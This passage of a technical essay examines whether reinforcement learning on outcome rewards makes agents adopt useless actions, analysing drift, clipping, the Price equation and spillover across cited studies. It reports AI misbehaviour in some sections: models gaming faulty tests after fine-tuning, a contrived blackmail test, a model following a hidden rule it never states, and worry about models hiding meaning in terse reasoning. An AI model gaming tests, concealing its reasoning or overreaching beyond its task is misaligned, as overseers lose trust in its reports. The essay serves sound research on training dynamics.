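In large training systems, the attempts often come from a version of the policy that is several updates old. Suppose the older version started servers 10% of the time and the current one does so 12% of the time. Without a correction, the average update would no longer be zero, even if starting a server changes nothing. In a situation where the agent usually succeeds, it would push the frequency back towards 10%. PPO and GRPO correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the action had no effect on the outcome under the older policy, this weighting makes the average update zero again, as long as clipping doesn't take effect.

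Stale data can do serious damage in other ways. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on attempts from a copy of itself that was refreshed only every 32 updates. Its reward collapsed after 320 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, but stayed stable for about 1,400 updates at $8 \times 10^{-8}$. Such a collapse wrecks useful behaviour, but it gives little evidence about whether useless actions become more likely relative to other actions.

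Two smaller departures from the theory remain. Plesner and colleagues point out that when the algorithm takes several steps on one batch, the later steps start from a policy that the same batch has already shaped, so their errors are not independent. They also note that Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales updates non-linearly, so a zero average gradient need not produce a zero average change. This second error doesn't obviously favour the useless action. In the example without a baseline, an optimiser that used only the direction of each push would move the server's logit 50 steps up and 450 steps down.

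### The reply from real training

*TRIAGE* argues that GRPO reinforces redundant actions in successful attempts and wastes part of the update by giving a nonzero advantage to harmless steps that achieve nothing. Both claims are true of individual attempts, but neither implies that the update pushes such steps in one direction on average. According to the paper's formula, the best correction for a class of steps is the average gap between their true advantage and the one GRPO gives them. If inert steps are equally common in successes and failures, the average gap is zero and no correction is needed. The small penalty that TRIAGE gives such steps is better understood as a way to discourage wasted time.

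This is a more exact form of the averaging-out argument in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the extreme case of random rewards, where no action affects the reward. The true gradient is then exactly zero, so performance averaged over many runs should stay flat.

Defenders of the hitchhiking argument can accept this result about averages and still object that a developer trains a model only once, on a limited number of batches. If 57 of the 100 attempts with a server pass in one batch instead of 50, the agent then starts more servers, and nothing guarantees that a later batch will undo the error. A language model also has no separate logit for starting a server at step 17 of one particular task. The same parameters produce all its behaviour, so an update that strengthens a good repair may also strengthen other things the model tends to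 do alongside it.

The objection is sound, but its two parts support different conclusions. Limited batches explain why a particular useless action might become more likely in a particular run, but not why useless actions in general should, because before training starts, chance is as likely to lower an action's probability as to raise it. Shared parameters could consistently raise the probability of useless actions, but only those that the model has linked to something that does improve the chance of success, and a server that merely happens to be present when the tests pass has no such link.

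## How chance and starting habits can entrench a useless action

In a small batch of attempts, luck can make a useless action look useful. Suppose the agent fixes the bug in a quarter of its attempts, and exactly two attempts in a batch include starting a server that doesn't help. With a baseline of 0.25, each pass counts +0.75 towards starting a server and each failure counts −0.25. Both attempts pass in 1 case out of 16, for a total of +1.5. One passes and the other fails in 6 cases, for +0.5, and both fail in the remaining 9, for −0.5. These totals average zero because the server doesn't affect the outcome, but no single total is zero. Leaving aside the attempts without a server, every such batch therefore makes the agent slightly more or less likely to start one.

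*Drift* is the random change in an action's probability that comes from which attempts training happens to sample. If a few lucky batches raise the server's probability from 2% to 3%, the average update is still zero afterward, so almost nothing pulls the probability back to 2%.

### How far luck carries an action

Suppose that at step 17 the agent either starts a server, with probability $p$, or carries on without one. Let $z$ be the server's logit, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\hat{A}$ the advantage that the algorithm attaches to the attempt. One attempt moves the logit by $\alpha\hat{A}(1-p)$ if the agent started a server and by $-\alpha\hat{A}p$ if it did not. When the server is inert, $\hat{A}$ has the same distribution in both cases, so the average move is zero. The average squared move is not:

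$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\Delta z)^2\bigr] = \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}^2]\,\bigl[p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2\bigr] = \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}^2]\,p(1-p)$$

This matters because probability is a curved function of the logit, with second derivative $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. Multiplying half of that by the average squared move gives the expected change in probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}^2]\,p^2(1-p)^2(1-2p)$$

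The formula is the author's own unpublished calculation. It is a special case of an expansion in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which points out that an update with a mean of zero can still change average behaviour, because its noise interacts with the curvature of whatever it changes.

The expected change in $p$ is positive when $p$ is below one half and negative when it is above, so rare useless actions become slightly more common on average and common ones slightly less so. For example, if the server action starts at a probability of 2%, raising its logit by 0.44 increases the probability to 3.1%, while lowering the logit by 0.44 reduces it to 1.3%. The average of the two results is 2.2%.

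That is roughly what 1,000 updates do with a learning rate of 0.1 and a mean squared advantage of 1. (This rate applies to a single logit. Neural networks use far smaller values, but each update moves many parameters that set the logit together.) The average gain is 0.2 percentage points, while individual runs typically end between 1.3% and 3.1%. In a single update, the random movement is about 150 times as large as the average one. Drift therefore supports the hitchhiking argument by pushing rare actions upward on average, but the push is tiny, and random variation far outweighs it in any particular run. Larger groups of attempts reduce both the average gain and the random movement. With coin-flip rewards and groups of eight, the variance in Mao and colleagues' formula is about an eighth of its value for single attempts, which cuts the average gain to an eighth and the typical random movement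 to about a third.

Chance has more effect on an action the agent takes about half the time. The expected change in the action's probability is zero, but the probability rises in some runs and falls in others. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) analyses a choice between two options with random rewards and no limit on the update. On average, an update makes the policy more one-sided if each option has a probability between 17.6% and 82.4%, and less one-sided otherwise. An agent that starts a server in half its attempts could therefore develop a strong habit of starting one or of not starting one. A run that reaches a probability near 0% or 100% also tends to stay there for a long time, because the agent seldom tries the alternative, so the probability changes slowly.

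In the best-known case of a habit supposedly built by luck, *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner put eight hungry pigeons in cages where a feeder opened at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six developed distinct rituals. One turned anticlockwise between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner thought each bird happened to be doing something when the food arrived, so it did that more often, and was then more likely to be doing it the next time food came. John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 with closer observation and disagreed. Most of their birds ended up pecking just before the food was due, including birds that had earlier been doing something else at that moment. Accidental pairing can't explain this switch, and Staddon and Simmelhag thought that pigeons expecting food are disposed to peck and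 that the timing of the food brought this out.

### When the commoner habit wins

Starting dispositions matter in policy-gradient training too. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's earlier training shapes the effects of reinforcement learning, showed this in a 2026 toy model with three strategies, two of which earn the same reward while the third earns less. Each strategy has its own logit, and the average gradient on that logit is the strategy's probability times its advantage. Since the two better strategies have equal advantages, the more probable one gets the larger gradient, and the gap between them keeps widening.

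Applied to the bug-fixing agent, the model might start like this, with a reward of 1 for fixing the bug and an average reward of 0.4:

| What the agent does | Probability | Advantage | Average push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug without a server | 0.3 | +0.6 | +0.18 |
| Fixes the bug and starts a server | 0.1 | +0.6 | +0.06 |
| Fails | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.24 |

Both kinds of success become more likely relative to failure, but success with a server becomes less likely relative to success without one. Under the average updates, the agent starts a server in 10% of attempts at first, about 12.5% when its success rate reaches 70%, 10% again at a success rate of 90%, and 4% at 99%. If the starting probabilities are swapped, so that 30% of attempts fix the bug with a server and 10% without, the agent ends up starting a server in 95% of attempts.

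This is consistent with the zero result because the two calculations describe different choices. For the zero result, starting a server was a separate decision with its own logit, and the agent was as likely to succeed with it as without. In the three-strategy model, the server comes bundled with a repair. Every attempt with a server passes, compared with a third of those without one (0.3 out of 0.9), so that strategy has a positive advantage even though the server adds nothing to the repair. If the model instead treated the repair and the server as two independent choices, the average update to the server's logit would be zero, and successes with and without a server would stay in the ratio of 1 to 3. Exact imitation of successes, which Russo analysed, also preserves that ratio. The widening gap comes from gradient updates to strategies that each have their own logit.

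The model therefore predicts that training entrenches habits agents already have. An agent that writes an unrequested summary file in most of its successful attempts may end up writing one almost every time. A server that appears in only 2% of attempts should become rarer relative to the clean repair if the agent can usually do the same repair without one. This is the opposite of the worry that hitchhiking turns rare overreach into common overreach. There is more reason to worry if the agent already has the bad habit before this stage of training, for instance because it imitated transcripts in which other agents overreached.

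Chance and starting habits can also combine. Geodesic simulated training on small samples of attempts, with the two good strategies equally likely at the start. When one gained an early lead by luck, the agent sampled it more often, and later updates increased the lead. Runs from the same starting point ended with very different mixtures of strategies, and the differences were larger with smaller batches and higher learning rates. In contrast, when a separate two-way choice drifts, a lucky gain persists but does not make further gains more likely.

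A starting habit can persist for a while even when an alternative would earn more reward. In another of Geodesic's simulations, an honest strategy solves 80% of tasks and a cheating strategy gets the reward every time. When the agent rarely cheats at first, it learns the honest strategy and switches to cheating only much later. The same mathematics applies to a useless action that wastes steps and makes a few attempts fail. Such an action could spread early because the agent already takes it often. If every update matched its average, the agent would eventually drop the action, but developers may stop training before then.

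Geodesic cautions that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. The exact dynamics depend on giving every strategy its own logit, and the simulations cover only one task. According to Geodesic, Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) have seen similar learning in real language models, but they had deliberately trained those models to mix several patterns of behaviour.

### Rewards from a coin flip

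In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Alibaba's mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarded answers by coin flip instead of checking them. No action can affect such a reward, so if a habit grows during training, its growth cannot be explained by any effect on the reward.

The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points from training on correct answers. Shao and colleagues also found similar improvements when they gave the reward 70%, 30% or 0.1% of the time, and no change when they never gave it. They rule out the explanation that accuracy rose because most rewarded answers were correct, since GRPO compares each answer with its group and most penalised answers would then be correct too.

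After training on random rewards, the model was more accurate, and the share of its answers containing Python code had risen from 65% to 95.6%. The model could not run the code and made up the output. Even so, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 35.0%, so a model that wrote more code scored better. Writing code could not have earned more reward during training, though, because the rewards were random. With real rewards, code first became more common, then gradually less common as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language, so an informative reward can evidently undo a habit that it first amplified.

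Random rewards produced little improvement in other models, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, and made some of them worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison and also found a clear gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but little or no benefit for a Llama model. Making a habit more frequent does not help if answers that use it are less accurate. One OLMo model already wrote code in 98% of its answers, and 21% of those answers were correct, compared with 40% of the rest.

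Shao and colleagues attribute the Qwen result mainly to clipping, which in their runs limited changes in a token's probability to 20% either way. A token with a probability of 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%. A token at 85% would reach it at 102%, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it from rising. Clipping therefore cuts short lucky increases for rare tokens but not for common ones. With clipping on, the average probability of the model's chosen tokens rose during training, and so did its use of code. With clipping off, the average probability stayed roughly constant, and some runs improved while others declined. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues state more firmly than in the original that clipping can amplify behaviour a model already favours, even when rewards contain no information.

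Chen and colleagues dispute that this explains the accuracy gains. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changed. But they agree that the model's choices became steadily more concentrated with clipping, and found that they became more spread out without it. This effect fits Park and colleagues' analysis and matters more to the entrenchment of useless actions than the dispute over accuracy does.

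A rival explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could reconstruct 3.8%. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. If contamination is the explanation, random rewards made the model more likely to recite what it had memorised. They would still have strengthened an existing tendency, though a different one.

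Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, the model's strength. When a coin flip decides the reward, a model that gets most answers right has fewer wrong answers rewarded, so random rewards do it less damage. They trained a strong Llama-based model that had learned from the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in the first 100 steps, before the training became unstable at around step 150. A smaller and weaker Qwen model, which may also have seen the test problems, showed no comparable gain. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

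Mao and colleagues have since found gains that none of these explanations fully accounts for. They generated new arithmetic problems, which makes memorised answers unlikely. They also took two versions of an OLMo model, from just before and just after a change in its training data, and trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs each, the later version gained an average of 13.7 percentage points from one set of responses and 4.5 from another, while the earlier version gained 2.9 and 0.6. The quality of the sampled responses cannot explain this gap, because both versions learned from the same ones.

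The most useful result for this question is that the outcome depended heavily on luck. Eight runs used the same training settings and started from the same version of the model, which solved 13.5% of the problems. They ended at 2.5%, 5%, 16%, 17.5%, 59%, 67.5%, 77% and 77.5%. The four best runs also ended up presenting answers differently. One used the requested answer marker every time, one used it about half the time and two never used it. The marker could not affect a coin-flip reward, so this is close to a direct observation of an incidental habit developing differently across runs.

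Many of the lucky gains did not last. Of 96 runs from twelve versions of the model, 35 reached 50% accuracy at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 finished at that level. Chance also plays a larger role in Mao and colleagues' set-up than in large-scale training, because each update used four attempts at a single problem. The average update may not have been exactly zero, as it would be under pure drift, because their training code adds a small extra term to the update and sampling leaves out the least likely tokens.

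The behaviour a prompt elicits also seems to matter. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real questions still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction too, no run scored above 23% at any test. Random rewards apparently acted on behaviour that the instruction had already elicited. By the same reasoning, a habit of starting servers has little chance to grow if the training prompts never lead the agent to start one.

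### One format crowds out the rest

Ordinary training with a real reward also narrows a model's habits. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models from scratch, so the exact contents of their training data were known. The data included collections of solved maths problems in distinct formats, some written as Python programs and some in ordinary language. The study then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct answer to a primary-school word problem. Models that began with a mixture of formats soon used one of them almost exclusively.

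The format that was most common at the start did not always win. In one run, 62% of the answers were initially in one code format and 28% in a more accurate one. The model switched to the more accurate format within a single pass through the training problems, which fits a reward that favours what works. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in the original training text, the model settled on that less accurate format, although the starting mixture was similar, and its overall accuracy dropped. Larger models mostly came to prefer ordinary language, even in one case where it had been the least common format at the start. Zhao and colleagues found that the most accurate format usually won. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model preserved some of the minority formats.

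*Select and Improve* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such evidence. In its experiments, models could use two styles of reasoning, each suited to a different type of problem. One style became much more frequent during training because the models learned which style to use for which problem. Its share of the answers closely matched the share of problems it suited, whether that was 50%, 75% or 90%. An agent that starts more servers after training may likewise have learned when they help, rather than amplified a habit.

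The smallest habit that Zhao and colleagues tracked is harder to explain by usefulness. One of their models was first trained on a single collection of Python solutions, in which each program opens with a description in quotation marks. The model initially used both single and double marks but settled on one kind during reinforcement learning, though Python treats them alike and the choice doesn't affect the answer. At the time, its accuracy was improving and it was also adopting the collection's other conventions, such as copying the question into the description and leaving out comments. The model may have settled on one kind of mark by chance, or because that kind was part of a style of solution that worked.

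## How useless actions rise with the plans that contain them

A style of quotation mark that earns no reward can still become more common if the style of solution that succeeds also tends to produce it. Similarly, an agent can come to start unneeded servers more often if it tends to start one while following a plan that works.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent begins each attempt by writing down one of two plans. The thorough plan is to reproduce the fault, read the surrounding code and check the repair, and it passes the tests 70% of the time. The minimal plan is to edit the first suspicious line, and it passes 40% of the time. The agent also starts a server in 30% of its thorough attempts and 5% of its minimal ones. Under either plan, the server makes no difference to the result. If the agent uses each plan half the time, 1,000 attempts look like this:

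| Plan | Attempts | With a server | Passes | Passes with a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 500 | 150 | 350 | 105 |
| Minimal | 500 | 25 | 200 | 10 |
| Both | 1,000 | 175 | 550 | 115 |

The agent started a server in 17.5% of all attempts but in 20.9% of the successful ones (115 out of 550). A model that exactly imitates the successes will therefore start one in 20.9% of its next attempts. The overall rate rises because 64% of the successes followed the thorough plan, up from half of all attempts. Within each plan, the agent started a server equally often in the successes and in all attempts, at 30% for the thorough plan and 5% for the minimal one.

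Each further round of imitation multiplies the odds that the agent uses the thorough plan by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. After five rounds the agent uses that plan 94% of the time and starts a server in 28.6% of its attempts. That rate cannot rise above 30%, which is the rate when the agent always uses the thorough plan.

This is compatible with the zero result for inert actions, which applies to the decision about the server once the plan is in the transcript. Under plain gradient training, the average push on the server's logit is zero after either a thorough plan or a minimal one. The thorough plan's own logit gets an average push of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, because that plan works better. Much the same holds for an agent that never writes its plan down, since the first files it opens and the first commands it runs already show its approach.

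There are about 70% more stray servers after training than before, but this increase alone doesn't show that training taught the agent to start servers. Sorting the attempts by plan would help explain it. If servers helped the thorough plan succeed, the share of thorough attempts with a stray server would rise above 30%. If they were only carried along with the plan, that share would stay at 30% while the thorough plan became more common.

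### How far a passenger can travel

Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking. A gene variant that does nothing for an animal can spread because it sits close to a useful variant on the same chromosome, so offspring tend to inherit both. Chromosomes exchange segments between generations, which sometimes separates the two variants and limits how far the useless one spreads. In the two-plan example, the plan and the server are only loosely linked from the start, because 70% of thorough attempts include no server. If every thorough attempt included one, the server's rate would rise towards 100%. Geodesic's bundled strategies are this extreme case, because a repair and a server share a single logit.

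Even an action that lowers the pass rate can become more common for a while if the plan that contains it is spreading. Suppose the agent passes 71.5% of the time without a server and 66.5% with one under the thorough plan, which still averages 70%, and the minimal plan is unchanged. After one round of imitation, the share of attempts with a server still rises from 17.5% to 20.0%. It peaks at 22.4% after four rounds, when most of the switch to the thorough plan is over. After that, the server's harm to the pass rate has the larger effect, and by the tenth round the share is slightly lower than at the start. A developer who stopped training at round four would ship an agent that used a server more often than it did before training, though further training would have reversed the increase.

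Hitchhiking can also make useless actions rarer. If instead the minimal plan passed 70% of the time and the thorough plan 40%, the share of attempts with a server would fall from 17.5% to 14.1% after one round and eventually to 5%. It's not obvious which case is more typical of real agents. Careful work may involve more setup, but agents also try things haphazardly when they are failing, and *InT* describes failed attempts at reasoning problems that were much longer than the successful ones. If stray actions occur mostly in failing attempts, training on outcomes will reduce them.

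An action's frequency in successes should be compared with its frequency in all attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent starts servers in 30% of attempts at an easy task that it passes 90% of the time, and in 5% of attempts at a hard task that it passes 10% of the time. Suppose also that, within each task, servers are equally common in successes and failures. If equal numbers of attempts at the two tasks are pooled, servers appear in 27.5% of successes but only 17.5% of attempts. Yet training the agent to imitate its successes exactly on each task would not change how often it starts servers on either one. GRPO avoids this particular confusion because it compares each attempt only with others at the same task.

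### The Price equation

The general rule behind the example comes from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 if an attempt contains a server and 0 if it doesn't, and let $T$ be the average of $s$, the share of attempts with a server. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update multiplies an attempt's probability. The new probabilities must still add up to one, so $\omega$ averages 1, and therefore

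$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The share of attempts with a server rises if the update favours attempts that contain one. George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies it to language models trained with GRPO. The full version has a second term for traits whose measurement changes along with the model. That term is zero for a server, because whether a given transcript contains one doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it.

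When a model exactly imitates its successes, $\omega$ is the reward divided by the average reward, so the change is the covariance between server and reward divided by the average reward. In the two-plan example, with $q$ the share of thorough attempts,

$$\Delta T = \frac{q(1-q)\,(0.70-0.40)\,(0.30-0.05)}{0.55} = \frac{0.25 \times 0.30 \times 0.25}{0.55} \approx 0.034$$

which is the rise from 17.5% to 20.9%. One plan has to succeed more often than the other, and it also has to contain more servers. If either gap is zero, nothing hitchhikes. The effect also dies away as $q$ approaches 1, so it produces a single rise and then stops. An agent that already used the thorough plan in 90% of attempts would start servers in 27.5% of them, and training could add at most another 2.5 percentage points.

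Soubki and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. It also had a trait, present or absent, that was correlated with quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. This is hitchhiking in the strict sense, because the trait itself had no effect on the reward. However, the setup favored hitchhiking, because each trait was a fixed part of its action and the model could not keep a good action while dropping the trait.

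Soubki and colleagues' experiment with a real language model is harder to interpret. They trained a small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, on four-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They then tested the model with wrong suggestions. It followed almost all of them if the suggestions in training had been right at least half the time. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on its answers when those in training had been right 10% or 25% of the time.

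Soubki and colleagues count this as hitchhiking because the reward never explicitly targeted agreement with the suggestion, but agreement did help the model earn reward. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. A model that can't do the sum therefore doubles its chances by copying a suggestion that is right 50% of the time, and gains nothing by copying one that is right 25% of the time. The results differ between those two conditions, as one would expect if the habit grew because it was useful. By the definitions used for the server, following suggestions had instrumental value in training and carried over to a test where it was harmful.

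Soubki and colleagues' opening illustration has the same difficulty. They treat the male long-tailed widowbird's tail, which is about half a metre long, as a trait that accompanies reproductive success without causing it. Yet in the field experiment they cite, males whose tails researchers had lengthened with glued-on feathers mated more successfully. A trait may therefore help cause selection even if the selection process was never intended to favour it.

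The Price equation cannot settle such questions because it is an identity, so it holds for any update and any trait, whatever the reason for the covariance. In the suggestion experiment, the predicted and measured changes differed by less than 0.033 on average. This shows that the sampling method works, but the equation would have fitted a useful habit just as well. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes between two versions of a model, and say it can't forecast the rest of a training run.

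They also tracked 15 internal features (recurring patterns of activity) in a larger Qwen model while it trained on primary-school word problems. Features initially associated with correct answers generally grew stronger, while those associated with wrong answers weakened. Most of this change happened within three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving afterward. A feature that contributed nothing but appeared alongside correct answers would behave roughly this way if its strength had an upper limit. Without interventions on the features, though, nobody can tell which of them helped produce the right answers.

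### When one update changes other behaviour

So far the server's rate under each plan has stayed fixed, which is why its overall rate stopped at 30%. In a real model, the rate under each plan can also change, because the same parameters produce all of the model's behaviour.

Suppose that an attempt has advantage $\hat{A}$ and that the algorithm reinforces action $a$ in situation $s$. To a first approximation, this changes the log-probability of starting a server in some other situation $s'$ by

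$$\alpha\,\hat{A}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{server} \mid s')$$

The dot product measures how much the updates for the two actions move the parameters in the same direction. If it is positive for checking a repair and starting a server, every update that teaches the agent to check its repairs also makes it slightly more likely to start servers, even in attempts that follow the minimal plan. The 30% ceiling then no longer applies, and nothing brings the rate back down, because the update from starting an inert server is itself zero on average.

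Animal breeders have met this second route too. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness. Soubki and colleagues recount that within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. If the same genes influence temperament and ears, a breeder can't separate the two traits by choosing among tame foxes. Useless variants on neighbouring genes, however, will eventually stop being inherited with the useful ones.

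The formula does not require the dot product to be positive for overreach. It could be negative, in which case learning to repair bugs would make the agent less likely to start servers. Spillover can also benefit the developer. In one set of experiments, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen beneficial traits, and found broad improvements on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including outside the areas used in training.

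Spillover is also hard to predict. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured the effect on all 24. Outside entrants and the research group then tried to predict the results from theories of how spillover works. A perfect theory could have scored a correlation of about 0.85 with the results, but the best entries scored roughly 0.3. Some entries left cells blank, which complicates the ranking but not enough to change this conclusion. The claim that training on repairs must spread the habit of starting servers is the kind of prediction that people are currently bad at making.

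### The goblins

The best-documented case of spillover in a commercial model is ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The models had started putting small creatures into their metaphors, and the habit became much more noticeable after GPT-5.4.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses on average. In training, OpenAI had used a reward signal meant to encourage this personality. It compared outputs for the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal gave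 higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to those without. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

Under the Nerdy personality, goblins were not incidental. Nobody had asked for them, but they raised the score, so the algorithm reinforced them, as it was supposed to. The case is relevant to hitchhiking only because goblins also appeared where no reward favoured them. OpenAI applied the reward signal only to outputs written with the Nerdy instructions, yet during training goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs written without those instructions.

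A shared change in the model would produce an equal proportional rise. If an update raises the word's logit by the same amount in every context, and the word is rare everywhere, it becomes more common by about the same factor everywhere. For illustration, if it doubled from 2% to 4% of responses under one set of instructions, it might go from 0.02% to 0.04% under another. Most of the absolute growth would still be in the contexts where the reward was given.

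OpenAI describes a second way that a rewarded habit can spread. It reuses some model outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given text. If those outputs contain the habit, the next model can learn it without any reward. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had removed the reward signal and filtered the training data by then, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

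An agent could show the same pattern if its reward favoured starting servers in one kind of task, for example because they speed up load testing, and it then started them during bug fixes, where they do nothing. Useless overreach could plausibly grow this way. But the habit would begin in tasks where starting a server was useful or the reward was faulty, so giving each step its exact credit would not have stopped the reward from favouring it there.

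### Clean answers from a bad prompt

Tendencies can also spread through examples whose final answers are all acceptable. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with a faulty test and a prompt that encouraged it to game the tests, typically by writing special code for the faulty test that doesn't solve the general problem. They sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones, and checked these with a second model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned models on these examples without the prompt that encouraged cheating.

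GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o gamed tests more often after this training, even though every answer they had learned from was honest. The likely cause is the reasoning that came before those answers. Half of the examples mentioned a test case in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. The training reinforced this reasoning along with the honest answers, and in new attempts it sometimes led to cheating.

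GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often gamed tests beforehand, did so less after training on the same examples. For them, the honest answers apparently outweighed the suspicious reasoning. But every model cheated more after this training than after training on examples that kept the encouraging prompt. The researchers did not train a model on the answers alone, which would be the most direct test of whether the reasoning was responsible. Reversing the mismatch between prompts can serve as a remedy.

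This supports the claim that bad tendencies can come along with good outcomes, but it gives less support to the claim that outcome rewards make those tendencies grow. The zero result requires attempts from the policy being trained, and these came from a model given a different prompt, which made talk of tests more common. The examples would have been full of such talk even if the researchers had picked them at random, and keeping only honest answers may well have reduced it. An agent trained on another agent's successful transcripts could learn to start stray servers for the same reason, whether or not attempts with servers succeeded more often.

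Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found a similar pattern in models at Google DeepMind. They studied unwanted traits that models had acquired from supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both traits came largely from the model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting those prompts did not. The remaining examples apparently still carried the trait, although Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of those examples were responsible.

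### Reasoning that outlives its use

Of all the possibly useless actions, researchers have studied written reasoning most closely, because they can easily remove it and see what changes. Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a model to approve or reject loan applications and rewarded it for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The model learned the rule but did not mention it, and wrote irrelevant reasoning about each application.

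The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that this text is a leftover. Its author predicted that the trained model would still follow the hidden rule if it had to answer at once, and Arditi tested this. The model followed the rule 99.5% of the time with its reasoning. When forced to give its recommendation first, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original instructions, which asked for reasoning, and 81.3% of the time under instructions that asked only for a recommendation.

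The essay attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, and the model clearly didn't need its reasoning for most applications. But even under the better of the two prompts, its error rate rose from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 5. The test can't separate the errors caused by the format from those caused by losing text that had helped the model.

Varying the hidden rule gives more direct evidence for the covariance account. Before training, Arditi and colleagues measured whether using the relevant attribute, such as the applicant's income, correlated with correct answers. Training tended to make the model mention the attribute more often when the correlation was positive and less often when it was negative. For example, a model that mentions income will probably favour applicants who have some. If the hidden rule is to approve applicants whose net income is below zero, mentioning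 income leads the model to wrong answers, and it earns more reward when it relies on an irrelevant attribute instead, such as a master's degree.

Early in training, the distracted talk of degrees had a positive advantage because it displaced sensible reasoning that gave the wrong answer. In that sense it helped the model, although the essay says such reasoning does not. Once the model could apply the rule without writing anything down, the text stopped affecting the answer, and the average update did nothing to remove it.

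Some useless actions were once useful, became common for that reason, and persisted after they stopped helping, whereas hitchhiking actions never helped. An agent might learn to start a spare server while its repairs are slow and unreliable, then keep starting one after it has learned to fix the bug on the main machine. An evaluator who tested only the finished agent would find a useless habit and could easily mistake it for one that had never helped.

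Even a small penalty for each word would change the outcome. In the discussion below the essay, one reader guesses that a length penalty would mostly eliminate useless reasoning, and the author agrees that it probably would. The author still advises against it because it might teach the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. A step limit has a similar effect on stray servers, but only if the agent comes close to the limit.

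Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured the same thing on a larger scale in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. To find out how much the reasoning mattered, they cut it off after each token and compared the probability of the model's final answer with its probability given the full reasoning. If the two barely differ wherever they cut, the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began.

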